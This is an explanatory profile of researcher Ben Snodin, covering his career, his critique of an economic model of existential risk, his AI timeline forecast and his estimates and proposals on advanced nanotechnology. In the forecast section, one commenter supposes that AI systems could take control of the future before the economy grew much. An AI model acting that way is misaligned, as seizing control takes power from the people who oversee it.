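# Ben Snodin on nanotechnology risk, longtermist priorities and building the AI safety field

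## Who Ben Snodin is and the ideas his work starts from

Ben Snodin, who now publishes as Benedict Bruckamp, is a British researcher best known for a few long posts on whether advanced nanotechnology (roughly, nanoscale technology with very powerful manufacturing capabilities) could threaten humanity's future, and whether anyone should prepare for it. He has also written about how new research fields take hold and how to start projects that reduce risk from AI. The posts date from 2020 to 2023, and most of their readers read them on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. His current job is testing AI models.

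### Career

Snodin studied physics and then took a doctorate at Oxford in DNA nanotechnology, the design of DNA strands that pair up and fold into tiny structures. He spent five years in finance as a quantitative analyst, building mathematical models. In March 2020 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, as a Senior Research Scholar. According to an older forum profile of his, he moved in early 2022 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. He first worked on nanotechnology there and later led the Existential Security Team. For part of 2022 he also co-led EA Pathfinder, a career-advice project he had co-founded.

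Bruckamp's current profile lists the later jobs in order but without dates. The first was project manager at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The next was research engineer on contract to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He is now a research scientist at SaferAI, a nonprofit concerned with managing AI risk, where he leads the work on model evaluations.

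At METR he ran evaluations for the organisation's time-horizon benchmark. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon, for example, completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months. One of the benchmark's main authors pointed out in a note that METR (2026) published that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, and that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which keeps the method of the March 2025 original and adds more tasks.

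SaferAI's work includes trying to quantify AI risk. One example is its 2025 technical report on using language models to simulate human experts' judgement, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites. Bruckamp is not one of the technical report's five authors.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists Ben Snodin as a member of its secretariat. He is one of eight people listed there from the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine people from the institute, and he is not among them.

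The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) put the secretariat in charge of administration. This included recruiting the writers, convening the panel of experts nominated by governments, gathering the panel's comments and coordinating the edits that followed. The secretariat could advise Bengio on whom to appoint and on making the text useful to policymakers, but he had the final decision on scope, writers and wording. The published report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, and the secretariat was further removed from the content than they were. Snodin's place in the list is therefore good evidence that he helped to manage a large international project, but not that he agrees with any given finding.

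### Four ideas behind the posts

Effective altruists try to do the most good, and they usually compare causes by asking how big a problem is, how few people already work on it and how much extra effort would help. Snodin wrote for readers who took this approach for granted. Most of them also took seriously longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority of our time.

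The argument for longtermism starts from the idea that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now. If humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them, so doing something today that reliably makes their lives better may matter more than almost anything done for the present. The argument depends on whether we can reliably help them, and the effects of most actions fade within decades or become impossible to foresee. A critic can agree that future people matter just as much and still doubt that anybody knows how to help them.

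Longtermists' best answer to that doubt is existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one even if nobody died. Since no later generation can reverse an existential catastrophe, making one slightly less likely now improves the prospects of everyone who comes after.

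Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition covers only the technology's effects, not how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. Snodin treats TAI both as a source of existential risk and as a point that separates forecasts into before and after. AI that powerful could speed up all other research, so a forecast about nanotechnology means little unless the forecaster says whether TAI comes first.

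### Does economic growth make humanity safer?

Snodin's first long post on the EA Forum, from 18 August 2020, was about economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, while a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, had shared a draft paper on the forum, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Technology creates dangers such as nuclear weapons but also ways to guard against them, and Aschenbrenner wanted to know which effect is stronger as the world gets richer. Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts wrote a series about the draft with help from the economist Philip Trammell. Holness-Tofts explained the model, and Snodin considered how far to believe it. Snodin warned readers that neither he nor Holness-Tofts had a background in economics, and that Trammell, who did, had supervised the original paper.

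In Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) the economy has two sectors. One produces consumption goods, the things people enjoy. The other produces safety goods, such as pandemic preparedness or treaties against the spread of weapons. Each sector has workers, who make the goods, and scientists, who improve the technology. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of existential catastrophe at a given moment, is

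δ = k × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here C is the total output of consumption goods, H is the total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β (beta) sets how strongly safety goods lower it.

If society keeps the same share of its people in each sector, C and H grow at the same pace in the long run, and each doubling of the economy multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). For illustration, if ε exceeds β by 0.1, each doubling raises the hazard by about 7%, and catastrophe eventually happens. A constant hazard also leads to catastrophe eventually. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite.

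People can change the shares, though. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes worth relatively more, so they move labour into safety. How quickly they do so depends on a third number, γ (gamma), which measures how sharply the benefit of extra consumption drops off. If ε is moderately larger than β, and γ is large enough, the hazard climbs for a while, peaks, and then falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve; pollution often follows one as countries get richer. The period around the peak is a "time of perils", in which a civilisation is rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for its safety. If ε is far larger than β, catastrophe is certain however quickly people reallocate labour.

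In this model, faster population growth can, surprisingly, reduce total risk. If the population grows by 2% a year for thirty years instead of 1%, more people produce more ideas and make the world richer, so society reaches the safe side of the curve sooner and runs less risk along the way. But if thirty years without growth follow and cancel out the boom, the world has run extra risk without ending up any richer than it would have been.

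Snodin sorted the paper's conclusions by how much they depend on the equation for the hazard rate. He had the least trust in the claim that humanity's fate depends on the gap between ε and β, and in the advice that follows from it, which is to act as though the gap is moderate because nothing will help if it is very large. He thought the paper should move someone with no prior opinion only slightly towards accepting either.

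His main reason was that ε and β may not be constants. Safety technology might be weak today and powerful later, perhaps thanks to advanced AI. An economist who measured both numbers perfectly in 2020 would then wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. Society can also in effect choose a smaller ε by switching to goods that rely on safer technologies, which lets people live as well as before at a lower risk. Trammell gave another reason for caution. In a variant he built with a fixed population, catastrophe was no longer certain even when ε far exceeded β, provided that γ was not too small. That result was provisional, but it suggests that the paper's bleakest finding depended partly on how Aschenbrenner had modelled population.

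Snodin thought the claim that faster growth lowers long-run risk was slightly more robust, though still not very robust. He thought the same of the claim that making people more patient is probably an easier way to improve safety than making them richer. One reader of Holness-Tofts's post calculated that, if γ were 1.1, cutting the rate at which people discount the future from 2% to 1.87% would improve safety as much as doubling everyone's consumption.

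Snodin accepted a few conclusions. One is that richer people would, if they chose well, spend more on protecting their future. Another is that a time of perils appears even in a very simple model, so people can think history contains one without holding a suspiciously long list of beliefs about future inventions. That is a fair reply to people who find the idea contrived, though it gives little reason to think we are living in such a time.

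He also endorsed an argument for speeding up growth when nobody knows whether growth helps or harms. The argument is that if growth always raises the risk and nobody can stop growth, humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, so only the worlds where growth lowers the risk are worth planning for. This reasoning works only if the effect of growth never changes direction, and Snodin said that was far from clear. In Aschenbrenner's curve, the hazard rises with wealth until it peaks, then falls as wealth keeps increasing.

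The most damaging reply came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who objected in the comments that the model treats safety spending as though all of humanity had jointly chosen the best policy. On that assumption, there would be no nuclear arsenals and the world would have stopped COVID-19 early. Real governments fund dangerous things because they fear their rivals, and they keep doing so however rich they become. Snodin had listed a milder form of this objection and answered that the model shows a best case. Shulman's point was that the best case leaves out nearly all of the problem. Another commenter thought neglect of future generations mattered more than rivalry between states. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future can make rivalry worse, because controlling that future becomes more valuable. Snodin conceded that he had not thought much about this question.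 He suggested including military spending in ε, which would keep the equation intact but would not explain why states arm themselves.

In Trammell's later version of the model, faster growth still usually lowers risk, except when policy failures are sufficiently extreme or the acceleration itself is dangerous. The first exception is compatible with Shulman's worry. The second is relevant to an objection Snodin had called weak, that risk might depend on how fast output grows as well as how large it is. His counterexample was a tenfold rise in electricity spending, with four-fifths of the money going to carbon capture. This shows that fast growth can be safe, but speed could still matter in other cases.

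### How to take his numbers

In 2020 Snodin used words to express how confident he was. Later he often used figures, though he tended to say he put little trust in them. In *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources* (2022), he put the chance of advanced nanotechnology in the next couple of decades at 1–2% if transformative AI (TAI) does not arrive, and called this a "wild guess". When a commenter found the estimate astonishingly high, Snodin defended it but said he was not especially convinced by it and was relying mostly on old notes.

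There is a sensible case for publishing a number like that, because "unlikely but possible" is hard to disagree with. A reader who would have said one in ten thousand can see that Snodin's figure is at least a hundred times higher and look for the assumption responsible. The drawback is that people are more likely to repeat the figure than the warning attached to it, and somebody who sees "1–2%" in another article may take it for the output of a model, when it is one informed person's opinion at a particular time. The difference between 1% and 2% carries almost no information, and his reasons deserve more attention than the exact figure. Anyone quoting the figure has to include the condition about TAI, because without it the estimate would be of a different probability.

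## How likely he thought advanced nanotechnology was by 2040

In May 2022 Snodin published *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, based on the equivalent of about nine months of full-time work over a twenty-month period. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4–5%. About three percentage points of that came from scenarios where transformative AI arrives first, and the rest was his 1–2% guess for nanotechnology without it.

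### What he was estimating

Snodin started from atomically precise manufacturing (APM), an idea that originated with the engineer Eric Drexler. Nanoscale machines would hold small molecules and press them into place, so that every atom of the product ends up where the design puts it. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a typical atom is 0.1–0.2 nanometres wide. Because people used the term loosely, Snodin gave it three definitions, each stricter than the one before:

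- **Core APM** is a system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products.
- **Complex APM** is core APM with intricate and very stiff machinery that works in a vacuum and performs many operations a second. It passes its products to larger and larger assembly systems until they reach everyday size. The machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise, and the assembly mostly mechanical.
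- **Consequential APM** is complex APM that makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less. Each kilogram of machinery has to turn out a kilogram of product within three days.

Core APM already exists in nature. A ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, is an atomically precise machine that joins amino acids into atomically precise products. No natural example meets the other two definitions, so Snodin relied on looser arguments. Small, stiff parts that move tiny distances can work very quickly, and a cubic centimetre has room for a trillion assembly systems a thousandth of a millimetre across. Some bacteria double their numbers in about ten minutes, which shows that a system with atomically precise parts can make its own weight in product very quickly, although bacteria are soft and wet and their product is more bacteria.

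His thresholds are much less demanding than Drexler's claims of $1 per kilogram and three hours. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the risks in 2015, that APM does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

Snodin thought his lower bar was still more than enough for the technology to be extremely important. One commenter's calculation suggests that a price of $1,000 per kilogram would not be enough on its own. At that price, a solar cell of ordinary thickness would cost about $5 per watt, well above the market price at the time, and batteries already cost less than that per kilogram. Most of the importance therefore has to come from how well the products perform, which the definition doesn't quantify.

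Snodin then widened the subject to advanced nanotechnology, which he defined as any technology that uses nanoscale machinery to finely image and control nanoscale processes, with manufacturing capabilities at least roughly equal to those of consequential APM. The machines could be floppy or rely on something other than mechanical positioning. He wanted the wider category because such a technology would matter for the same reasons, and because he doubted that Drexler's version would be the one developed. If advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, he guessed there was about an 80% chance that it would not look like complex APM.

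### Whether anyone could ever build it

Snodin gave complex APM a 50% chance of being feasible, meaning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it, whether or not doing so made economic sense. He knew of no convincing argument against its feasibility, but would not have been very surprised to learn that the necessary parts can't be made because the choice of atoms is limited and their sizes are fixed.

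He gave consequential APM a 10–50% chance of being feasible if complex APM is, which makes 5–25% overall. It might not be feasible because the machinery breaks down too often or costs too much to maintain, or because no designs turn its theoretical advantages into better products. For advanced nanotechnology he guessed 20–70%, about three times his figure for consequential APM, because it covers many more possible technologies. He chose the multiplier based on what felt reasonable.

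He gave some weight to the fact that nobody had refuted *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, despite some attention to the question. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* goes further and argues that the range of possible designs is so large that engineers could probably find a way round most arguments for impossibility. That is a reasonable point about what physics permits, but it is much less relevant to whether advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, because a large range of designs also takes a long time to search.

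### Why progress was slow, and what could change that

Snodin guessed that the world had come about 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another 315 years, so finishing by 2040 would require progress about seventeen times faster. He expected the engineering to be enormously hard. He also saw few commercial uses for the first steps, which gives companies little reason to pay for them.

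He described two routes to advanced nanotechnology. The "hard path" uses scanning probe microscopes, instruments with an extremely fine tip that can image a surface and push single atoms. IBM first moved atoms this way in 1989, and Snodin thought the technique had improved little since. He guessed that work aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology received $10–100 million a year, most of it for this path, at the company Zyvex and in a project at Canadian Bank Note.

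The "soft path", which Drexler favoured, starts by building with proteins or similar molecules. An early step would be to use a protein structure to hold other molecules in position while they react. Nobody had done this by 2022, though Snodin thought a version with DNA might come soon. He considered the soft path more promising, but admitted that he had mostly picked up this opinion from people around him, who had probably got it from Drexler.

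Faster progress was still possible. Few people had made a serious, well-funded attempt, so there was little evidence about how quickly such an attempt would progress. AI was already helping scientists predict how proteins fold, which matters for the soft path. Snodin thought that if the technology turned out to be far easier to develop than it looked, it would most likely be through the hard path.

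Snodin's median arrival date for advanced nanotechnology was about 2110, assuming the technology is feasible at all. He pointed out that without that assumption there may be no median, since someone who thinks a technology is less than 50% likely to be possible can't give it a 50% chance of arriving by any date. In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson had guessed that it was 100–300 years away.

### The AI forecast behind the estimate

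Much of the 4–5% estimate depends on when TAI arrives. Snodin had published a forecast of this in May 2021, which he had spent about 40 hours on, and said he had no special expertise. He put the probability of TAI at 5% by 2030, 14% by 2040 and 21% by 2050.

He built the forecast from an inside view, meaning his own reasoning about how AI might develop, and an outside view, which was a weighted average of other people's forecasts. In the outside view, he gave 50% of the weight to a method by Tom Davidson that reasons from broad reference classes instead of the details of AI, with part of that share going to a version Snodin had adapted. He gave 20% to a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and 10% each to a 2016 survey of AI researchers, people who expected TAI soon, and one forecaster who expected it late.

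Snodin then listed his possible biases and adjusted for them by feel. He delayed the inside-view forecast by three years and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1, and he delayed the outside-view forecast by seven years. His final forecast gave 20% of the weight to the adjusted inside view, 40% to the adjusted outside view and 40% to the unadjusted outside view. Almost all the forecasts in the outside view came from people in or near effective altruism, so the outside view, which had 80% of the total weight, was less independent of the people around him than its name suggests.

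The most disputed number was in the inside view. Snodin asked whether human-level AI would be transformative if somebody built it, and multiplied three guesses:

- a 90% chance that it would not cause a global catastrophe;
- a 70% chance that, without a catastrophe, it would not cause an extraordinary rise in economic growth;
- a 90% chance that, without either of those, it would not change the world's course in some other way.

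He gave human-level AI a 57% chance of *not* being transformative, which he got by multiplying three guesses (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57). The middle guess lowered the result most. He had in mind growth above 20% a year for a couple of decades, which he thought very hard for any technology to produce. He had once worked on an automated trading system, and the experience convinced him that automation is difficult.

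One commenter found 57% very hard to believe and wrote that "10% would be a stretch". If factories can produce intelligent workers, the commenter argued, those workers can improve robots and solar panels, which can then build more of themselves. Living things can already copy themselves quickly, and cyanobacteria can double in 6–12 hours. Snodin had also cited Hanson for the idea that automation proceeds at a steady pace. The commenter answered that Hanson, in his own book on the subject, predicts annual growth above 400,000% once machines can fully replace human labour.

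Snodin partly agreed with the commenter. He had defined human-level AI as AI that does "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks as well as any human and at no greater cost, while the commenter seemed to mean something like a human mind, only better. With that kind of AI, Snodin would consider a transformation significantly more likely, though probably not 90%, but he would also expect that AI to arrive somewhat later. Another commenter objected to measuring transformation by economic growth, because AI systems could take control of the future before the economy grew much.

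The commenters were right that Snodin's 57% chance of human-level AI not being transformative was too high for AI that can replace people across the board, but correcting it would have had only a small effect on his forecast. His inside view gave transformative AI about a 20% chance by 2100. Raising the chance that human-level AI is transformative from 43% to 90% would roughly double that. Since the inside view had only a fifth of the weight, his overall forecast for 2100 would have risen by about four percentage points.

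### The 2022 sum

Snodin estimated the chance that transformative AI (TAI) comes first and advanced nanotechnology follows by 2040. He multiplied three probabilities: 16% that TAI arrives by 2040, 50% that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and 40% that somebody develops it between TAI's arrival and 2040 if both of those hold. The result is 3.2%, which he rounded to 3%. The 16% is slightly above his 2021 figure, and he had since said he would raise his 2021 figures by a few points.

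Snodin guessed the 1–2% for nanotechnology without TAI directly rather than calculating it. Daniel Eth, a former colleague who had also studied APM, independently guessed 1% for roughly the same event and thought his figure might change by up to a factor of ten. Adding the two parts of Snodin's estimate gives 4–5%, which he called "very made up and not stable".

A range of one percentage point looks more precise than the inputs allow. His feasibility guess ran from 20% to 70%, but the sum uses only a value near the middle. Using the ends of that range would put the first part of the sum between 1.3% and 4.5%.

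Estimates of the chance of TAI have changed more than any other part of the calculation since he wrote. Before his 40 hours of work in 2021, Snodin's gut feeling was a 50% chance of TAI by about 2070. Afterwards, he put it at only about 40% by 2100. By late 2026 many AI forecasters expected TAI within years, which makes the 16% chance by 2040 in his sum look far too low. The table shows the first part of his sum recalculated with an illustrative figure of 80%. Only the first row is Snodin's own calculation.

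| Chance of TAI by 2040 | Chance that nanotechnology is feasible | Chance it follows by 2040 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 50% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 16% | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 16% | 70% | 40% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |

The last row accounts for the fact that earlier TAI would also leave more time for nanotechnology to follow. In Snodin's 2021 forecast, nearly two-thirds of the chance of TAI by 2040 fell after 2030, so the 40% mostly covered cases where nanotechnology had less than ten years to follow. If TAI arrives around 2030, the same reasoning supports a higher probability.

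The 1–2% would shrink, since it covers only futures in which nanotechnology arrives before TAI. If it scales with the chance that TAI has not arrived by 2040, it drops below 0.5%. Updating Snodin's estimate would therefore give a much larger total but a smaller chance of nanotechnology arriving in a world that still resembles the present one. He doubted that planning for nanotechnology after TAI would be much use, so the larger total does not by itself strengthen the case for preparing.

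### The objection that 1% is a hundred times too high

The commenter who called Snodin's figures astonishingly high put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 below 1 in 10,000 and considered even that conservative. The commenter argued that no existing research programme was leading to the technology, and that there was neither a profit motive nor an arms race to start one. Even a huge project would have to invent the molecules, the methods for making and assembling them, and the systems for power and information in about the time it takes to train three generations of graduate students. The commenter also thought simulations were too slow and inaccurate to let researchers do much of this work in parallel.

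The commenter also said that scientists who decide Drexler's scheme will not work have little reason to publish a refutation, because it would neither help their own research nor improve their reputation. Snodin accepted this point about incentives but still counted the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence.

He agreed that the world was not on course for advanced nanotechnology in 20 years. But he thought 99.99% confidence that it wouldn't arrive by then was very hard to justify, because in the most extreme tenth of outcomes, some assumption that seemed certain usually proves false. The main scenario behind his 1–2% estimate was AI that falls short of TAI but still greatly speeds up the relevant science. He offered to support the commenter in making a fuller case, since a convincing argument for a probability below 1 in 10,000 would be valuable to funders.

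The commenter replied with a list of technical doubts, expanded in January 2023, and most of them concerned *Nanosystems*:

- **Friction.** Some of the best candidates for nanoscale bearings, such as carbon nanotubes nested inside one another, seem to have friction orders of magnitude worse than Drexler's figures.
- **Dissipation.** Moving parts lose energy as heat, and the machinery has to get rid of it. The commenter thought the physics of vibrating solids might limit the efficiency of stiff parts more tightly than Drexler had allowed, and that surfaces which touch without bonding would add to the losses.
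- **Stiffness.** Drexler mostly analysed parts in isolation. An arm that can position a molecule precisely is of little help if the object under construction wobbles relative to the arm. Nanotubes resist twisting perhaps a hundred times better than the rotary motors of bacteria, but going further would be difficult.

The friction problem may apply to nanotubes more than to bearings in general. *Evaluating The Friction Of Rotary Joints In Molecular Machines* (2017) describes room-temperature simulations of two bearings of similar size, a pair of nested nanotubes and a hypothetical joint that turns on single carbon bonds inside a rigid, diamond-like housing. The nanotubes had 120 times as much friction, about what earlier studies had reported. A better bearing therefore seems physically possible, but nobody had made this one. Experiments on nanotubes were scarce too. In 2013, researchers comparing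 nanotube simulations had only one measurement of friction in a rotating nanotube to check them against.

These doubts apply more to complex APM, whose parts have to be stiff, than to the soft or unfamiliar machines that Snodin thought more likely. They therefore don't justify lowering his estimate to 1 in 10,000 on their own. The stronger objection is the lack of any programme, which applies to every version.

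Part of the gap also arose because they were estimating different things. The commenter would not have been surprised if machines could make typically biological products perhaps a hundred times more productively than living things do, and called this closer to a "1% by 2040 scenario". Making a wide range of other products would be much harder. Snodin's definition requires that wide range, so the commenter's lower number is the one that applies to it.

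Snodin's reply about overconfidence is a reason to doubt any figure as low as 1 in 10,000, but a weak reason to choose 1%. As the commenter saw, if reluctance to be certain sets a minimum, a long chain of unlikely steps ends up with about the same probability as a short one. The 1–2% therefore rests mostly on the AI scenario. The commenter expected machine learning to help little, because the structures involved are so unlike the ones it has learned from. AI does far more scientific work in 2026 than it did in 2022, which makes the scenario easier to believe, but the same progress makes it more likely that TAI comes first.

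### What a billion dollars might buy

Peter McCluskey, who had been involved in a nanotechnology start-up twenty years earlier, thought much faster progress was possible. In a comment on Snodin's post, he guessed that Drexler's technology would probably take less than ten years with about a billion dollars and an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme. He had not followed the field closely in recent years, and he did not predict that anybody would try. He thought investors would wait a long time for a return, and that customers of the first company to sell an assembler could use it to build better ones. A rich enthusiast or a new cold war, he thought, might still lead to an attempt.

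Snodin estimated that the world was already spending $10–100 million a year on fairly well-directed work. At the top of that range, total spending would reach McCluskey's $1 billion within a decade. If McCluskey is right, then, the work mainly lacks organisation. That is a lot to assume, since Apollo-level competence is rare and Apollo had a far larger budget.

Past forecasts have done badly. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* recounts that Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years. Researchers who tried to build with diamond did not get far either. According to a forum contributor who had corresponded with one of the experimentalists, they were trying to place two carbon atoms on a carbon surface, and the work stalled around 2010 because they could not image diamond surfaces reliably. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, by Jacob Rintamaki, calls the technical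 progress since 1992 mixed. It also points out that people worked out some of the theory of computers and rockets decades before anyone built working ones.

*Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024) describes MSEP.one, the open-source software Drexler launched that year for designing atomically precise machinery. Better design tools could help with the problem of untested parts, though someone would still have to make the parts.

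The physicist Richard Jones offers a reason to doubt the 40% in Snodin's calculation. In 2005 he listed six practical obstacles to Drexler's scheme, and in *The slow road to digital matter*, written about twenty years later, he saw little progress on them. The successes he sees, such as structures built from DNA and the particles that deliver mRNA vaccines, borrow their methods from cells, where parts assemble themselves in wet, constantly jostling surroundings. Jones argues that powerful AI might plausibly deliver Drexler's version quickly if politics had held it back, but that it is not clear AI will help if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology. This objection is weaker against Snodin than against Drexler, because advanced nanotechnology includes machines that work more like cells, provided that they can match the output of consequential APM, which nobody has shown they can do.

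## Whether to prepare for nanotechnology now, and how technology fields take hold

Snodin thought advanced nanotechnology was unlikely to arrive by 2040, but that it would probably matter a great deal if it did. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, he put the chance of very dramatic effects at 70% if it arrived within 20 years and before transformative AI. He said he based this mostly on finding it hard to imagine the technology not being a big deal, and that his imagination might not be very good. He guessed a 1–2% chance of it arriving in that period, and multiplying the two estimates gives a roughly 1% chance that it both arrives then and has very dramatic effects.

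### What the technology could do

One danger is that many more people could make highly destructive weapons. Machines that make almost anything cheaply might also make nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, and if governments failed to control these machines, a small group could do damage that today takes a state. Governments might also use the machines to build weapons more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than existing ones. As evidence that a state might want such weapons, Snodin pointed to the Soviet Union, which worked on making smallpox deadlier and able to defeat vaccines. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) gives more mundane examples, including novel kinds of drone, and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that would take far less effort to build than today's.

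The same manufacturing power could make the world safer if states replaced their nuclear and biological weapons with ones that were more useful and less likely to end civilisation. It could also produce cheaper and better computers, which might bring TAI sooner. Snodin tentatively expected the effect on computers to come first.

He could not say whether all this would be good or bad overall, or even whether he would rather learn that the technology was coming sooner or later than expected. Some effects could be good or bad. For instance, cheap insect-sized drones might let a government watch and control everybody, which could entrench a terrible regime but could also stop a terrorist from building a bomb.

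Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, assessed whether APM would be good overall by considering its effects in each area. They expected benefits for material wealth, the environment, space travel and nuclear disarmament, and harm from violence by rogue groups and from faster AI. They leaned towards a net benefit but drew no definite conclusion. The environmental effect was perhaps the largest, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might effectively solve climate change. Snodin also listed both, but among the less important effects, because he was asking mainly about existential risk. Two people can therefore agree about what APM would do and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Solar power has also become much cheaper since 2018 without APM, which reduces APM's environmental benefit.

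Snodin's list of possible state weapons included "grey goo", self-replicating nanoscale machines that turn the whole world into copies of themselves. One commenter doubted that this was a serious risk, because living things already include millions of kinds of self-replicating nanoscale machinery and none has come close to taking over the planet. Organisms that thrive in one environment tend to do worse in others, predators multiply when their prey does, and organisms that live on sunlight can't move quickly. The commenter accepted that human designers might overcome limits that evolution could not, but thought a weapon that also destroys its owner would have little strategic appeal.

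Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not happen by accident and would have to be deliberately designed. He thought it was physically possible but less likely than other dangers, which would come first. Snodin's argument doesn't depend on grey goo, since the other effects he describes require only a cheap and flexible way of making things.

### Whether to start now or wait

Snodin's case for nanotechnology strategy research, meaning work on how to make the technology's arrival go well, rested on four claims. The technology could greatly raise or lower existential risk, and there was a small but real chance that it would arrive within 20 years, even without transformative AI. Very little good work existed on the subject, and progress seemed possible.

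The last step was the hardest to support because, as Snodin admitted, there were no tangible interventions yet. He suggested three projects. Researchers could ask well-informed people what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, and look for agreement. They could forecast when its most important effects would become possible. They could also list the most important research groups and bottlenecks and watch them for signs of surprising progress.

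He considered the objection that the first two steps might reflect ignorance, and that a little more research could show that the chance of early arrival is too small to bother with. He answered that this was an argument about which project to do first. That seems right, but it favours starting with the forecasts, because a low enough probability would make the rest of the work unnecessary.

The main argument for waiting was that people would probably see the technology coming. Snodin expected a long period in which companies and universities worked on it openly, as they do on AI. Even if a government tried to build it in secret, informed people would probably notice that the relevant academics had stopped publishing. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed for its report also thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer unless it came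 from a secret project.

But Snodin noticed that we can't rely on a long warning if the technology arrives soon. A thirty-year build-up would rule out arrival within twenty years. If the technology does arrive by 2040, it will probably be because progress was surprisingly fast, which would also tend to mean less warning.

Waiting is also riskier if the research has to happen in sequence. If ten people could do in one year what one person does in ten, funders could wait for a warning before hiring them. That wouldn't work if each piece of research builds on the one before, or if newcomers need years to learn the subject. Snodin was very uncertain about this but thought the work was probably at least a bit sequential. He also saw some value in being among the first to act once progress picked up. He concluded that a few people should lay the foundations and monitor progress, and that effective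 altruists should be ready to move many more people into the area if progress accelerated.

Open Philanthropy thought policy research might be better left until experts agreed more about whether APM was feasible. Umbrello and Baum, however, argued that early study is worthwhile because a young field is easier to steer. Once a field grows, institutions and careers depend on it, and restricting it becomes harder even if it turns out to be dangerous. Early research on feasibility would address both concerns better than early policy advice, which could easily be wrong and hard to take back.

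### How many people, and the risk of speeding things up

Snodin suggested that within three years two or three people should each be spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy, rising to perhaps four full-time equivalents (FTE) after five years. The three-year target amounts to at least 1–1.5 FTE. He estimated that longtermist effective altruists had devoted 0–0.5 FTE to the subject at any given time over the previous five years, so the target would be a large relative increase but still very little labour.

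Snodin ranked nanotechnology strategy slightly below AI safety, AI governance and research on biological risks for someone equally suited to all four. He thought people whom nanotechnology suited better, such as scientists with doctorates in chemistry, physics or biology, could fill the few places. McCluskey, the commenter who had once worked at a nanotechnology start-up, thought the main need was for better think-tanks to advise politicians on military and political questions, which calls for different skills.

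The commenter who put the chance of the technology arriving by 2040 below 1 in 10,000 thought full-time work was premature. At that probability, preparing for 2040 would be worth about a hundredth of what Snodin's figures imply, and even one half-time position might be hard to justify. The disagreement is mainly about the probability, because Snodin was asking for only a few people to work on it.

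He was more worried about the harm the research could do. He thought trying to speed up the technology was probably a bad idea because the effects could be very good or very bad, faster progress might be hard to reverse since it attracts more interest and money, and waiting might bring better information. A strategy researcher could accidentally speed up the technology by making it sound exciting or by publishing a map of the technical routes to it. Stressing its military uses could push development in a dangerous direction. Poor early work might also put policymakers off the subject for years.

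Snodin suggested that funders could ask researchers not to share their work outside a trusted circle without approval from particular people. This would make it harder to consult people who want to build the technology, who are often the most useful ones to talk to. One commenter angrily complained that the whole approach gave no value to the billions of lives APM might improve or save. The comment broke the forum's rules on civility, but delay would harm people alive now who could have benefited from APM. Snodin's position makes most sense to someone who gives great weight to irreversible mistakes and expects to learn something by waiting, though people will learn little about the risks unless somebody studies them.

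### What came of the proposal

In August 2022 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a problem profile that drew heavily on Snodin's post. It rates the area "sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities. It credits Snodin with estimating that about one full-time equivalent (FTE) was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. He had given 0–0.5 FTE for longtermists and 0.2–0.6 for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the technology, so one FTE is near the top of his combined range. 80,000 Hours wanted at least two or three people working full time, about twice the minimum Snodin had asked for.

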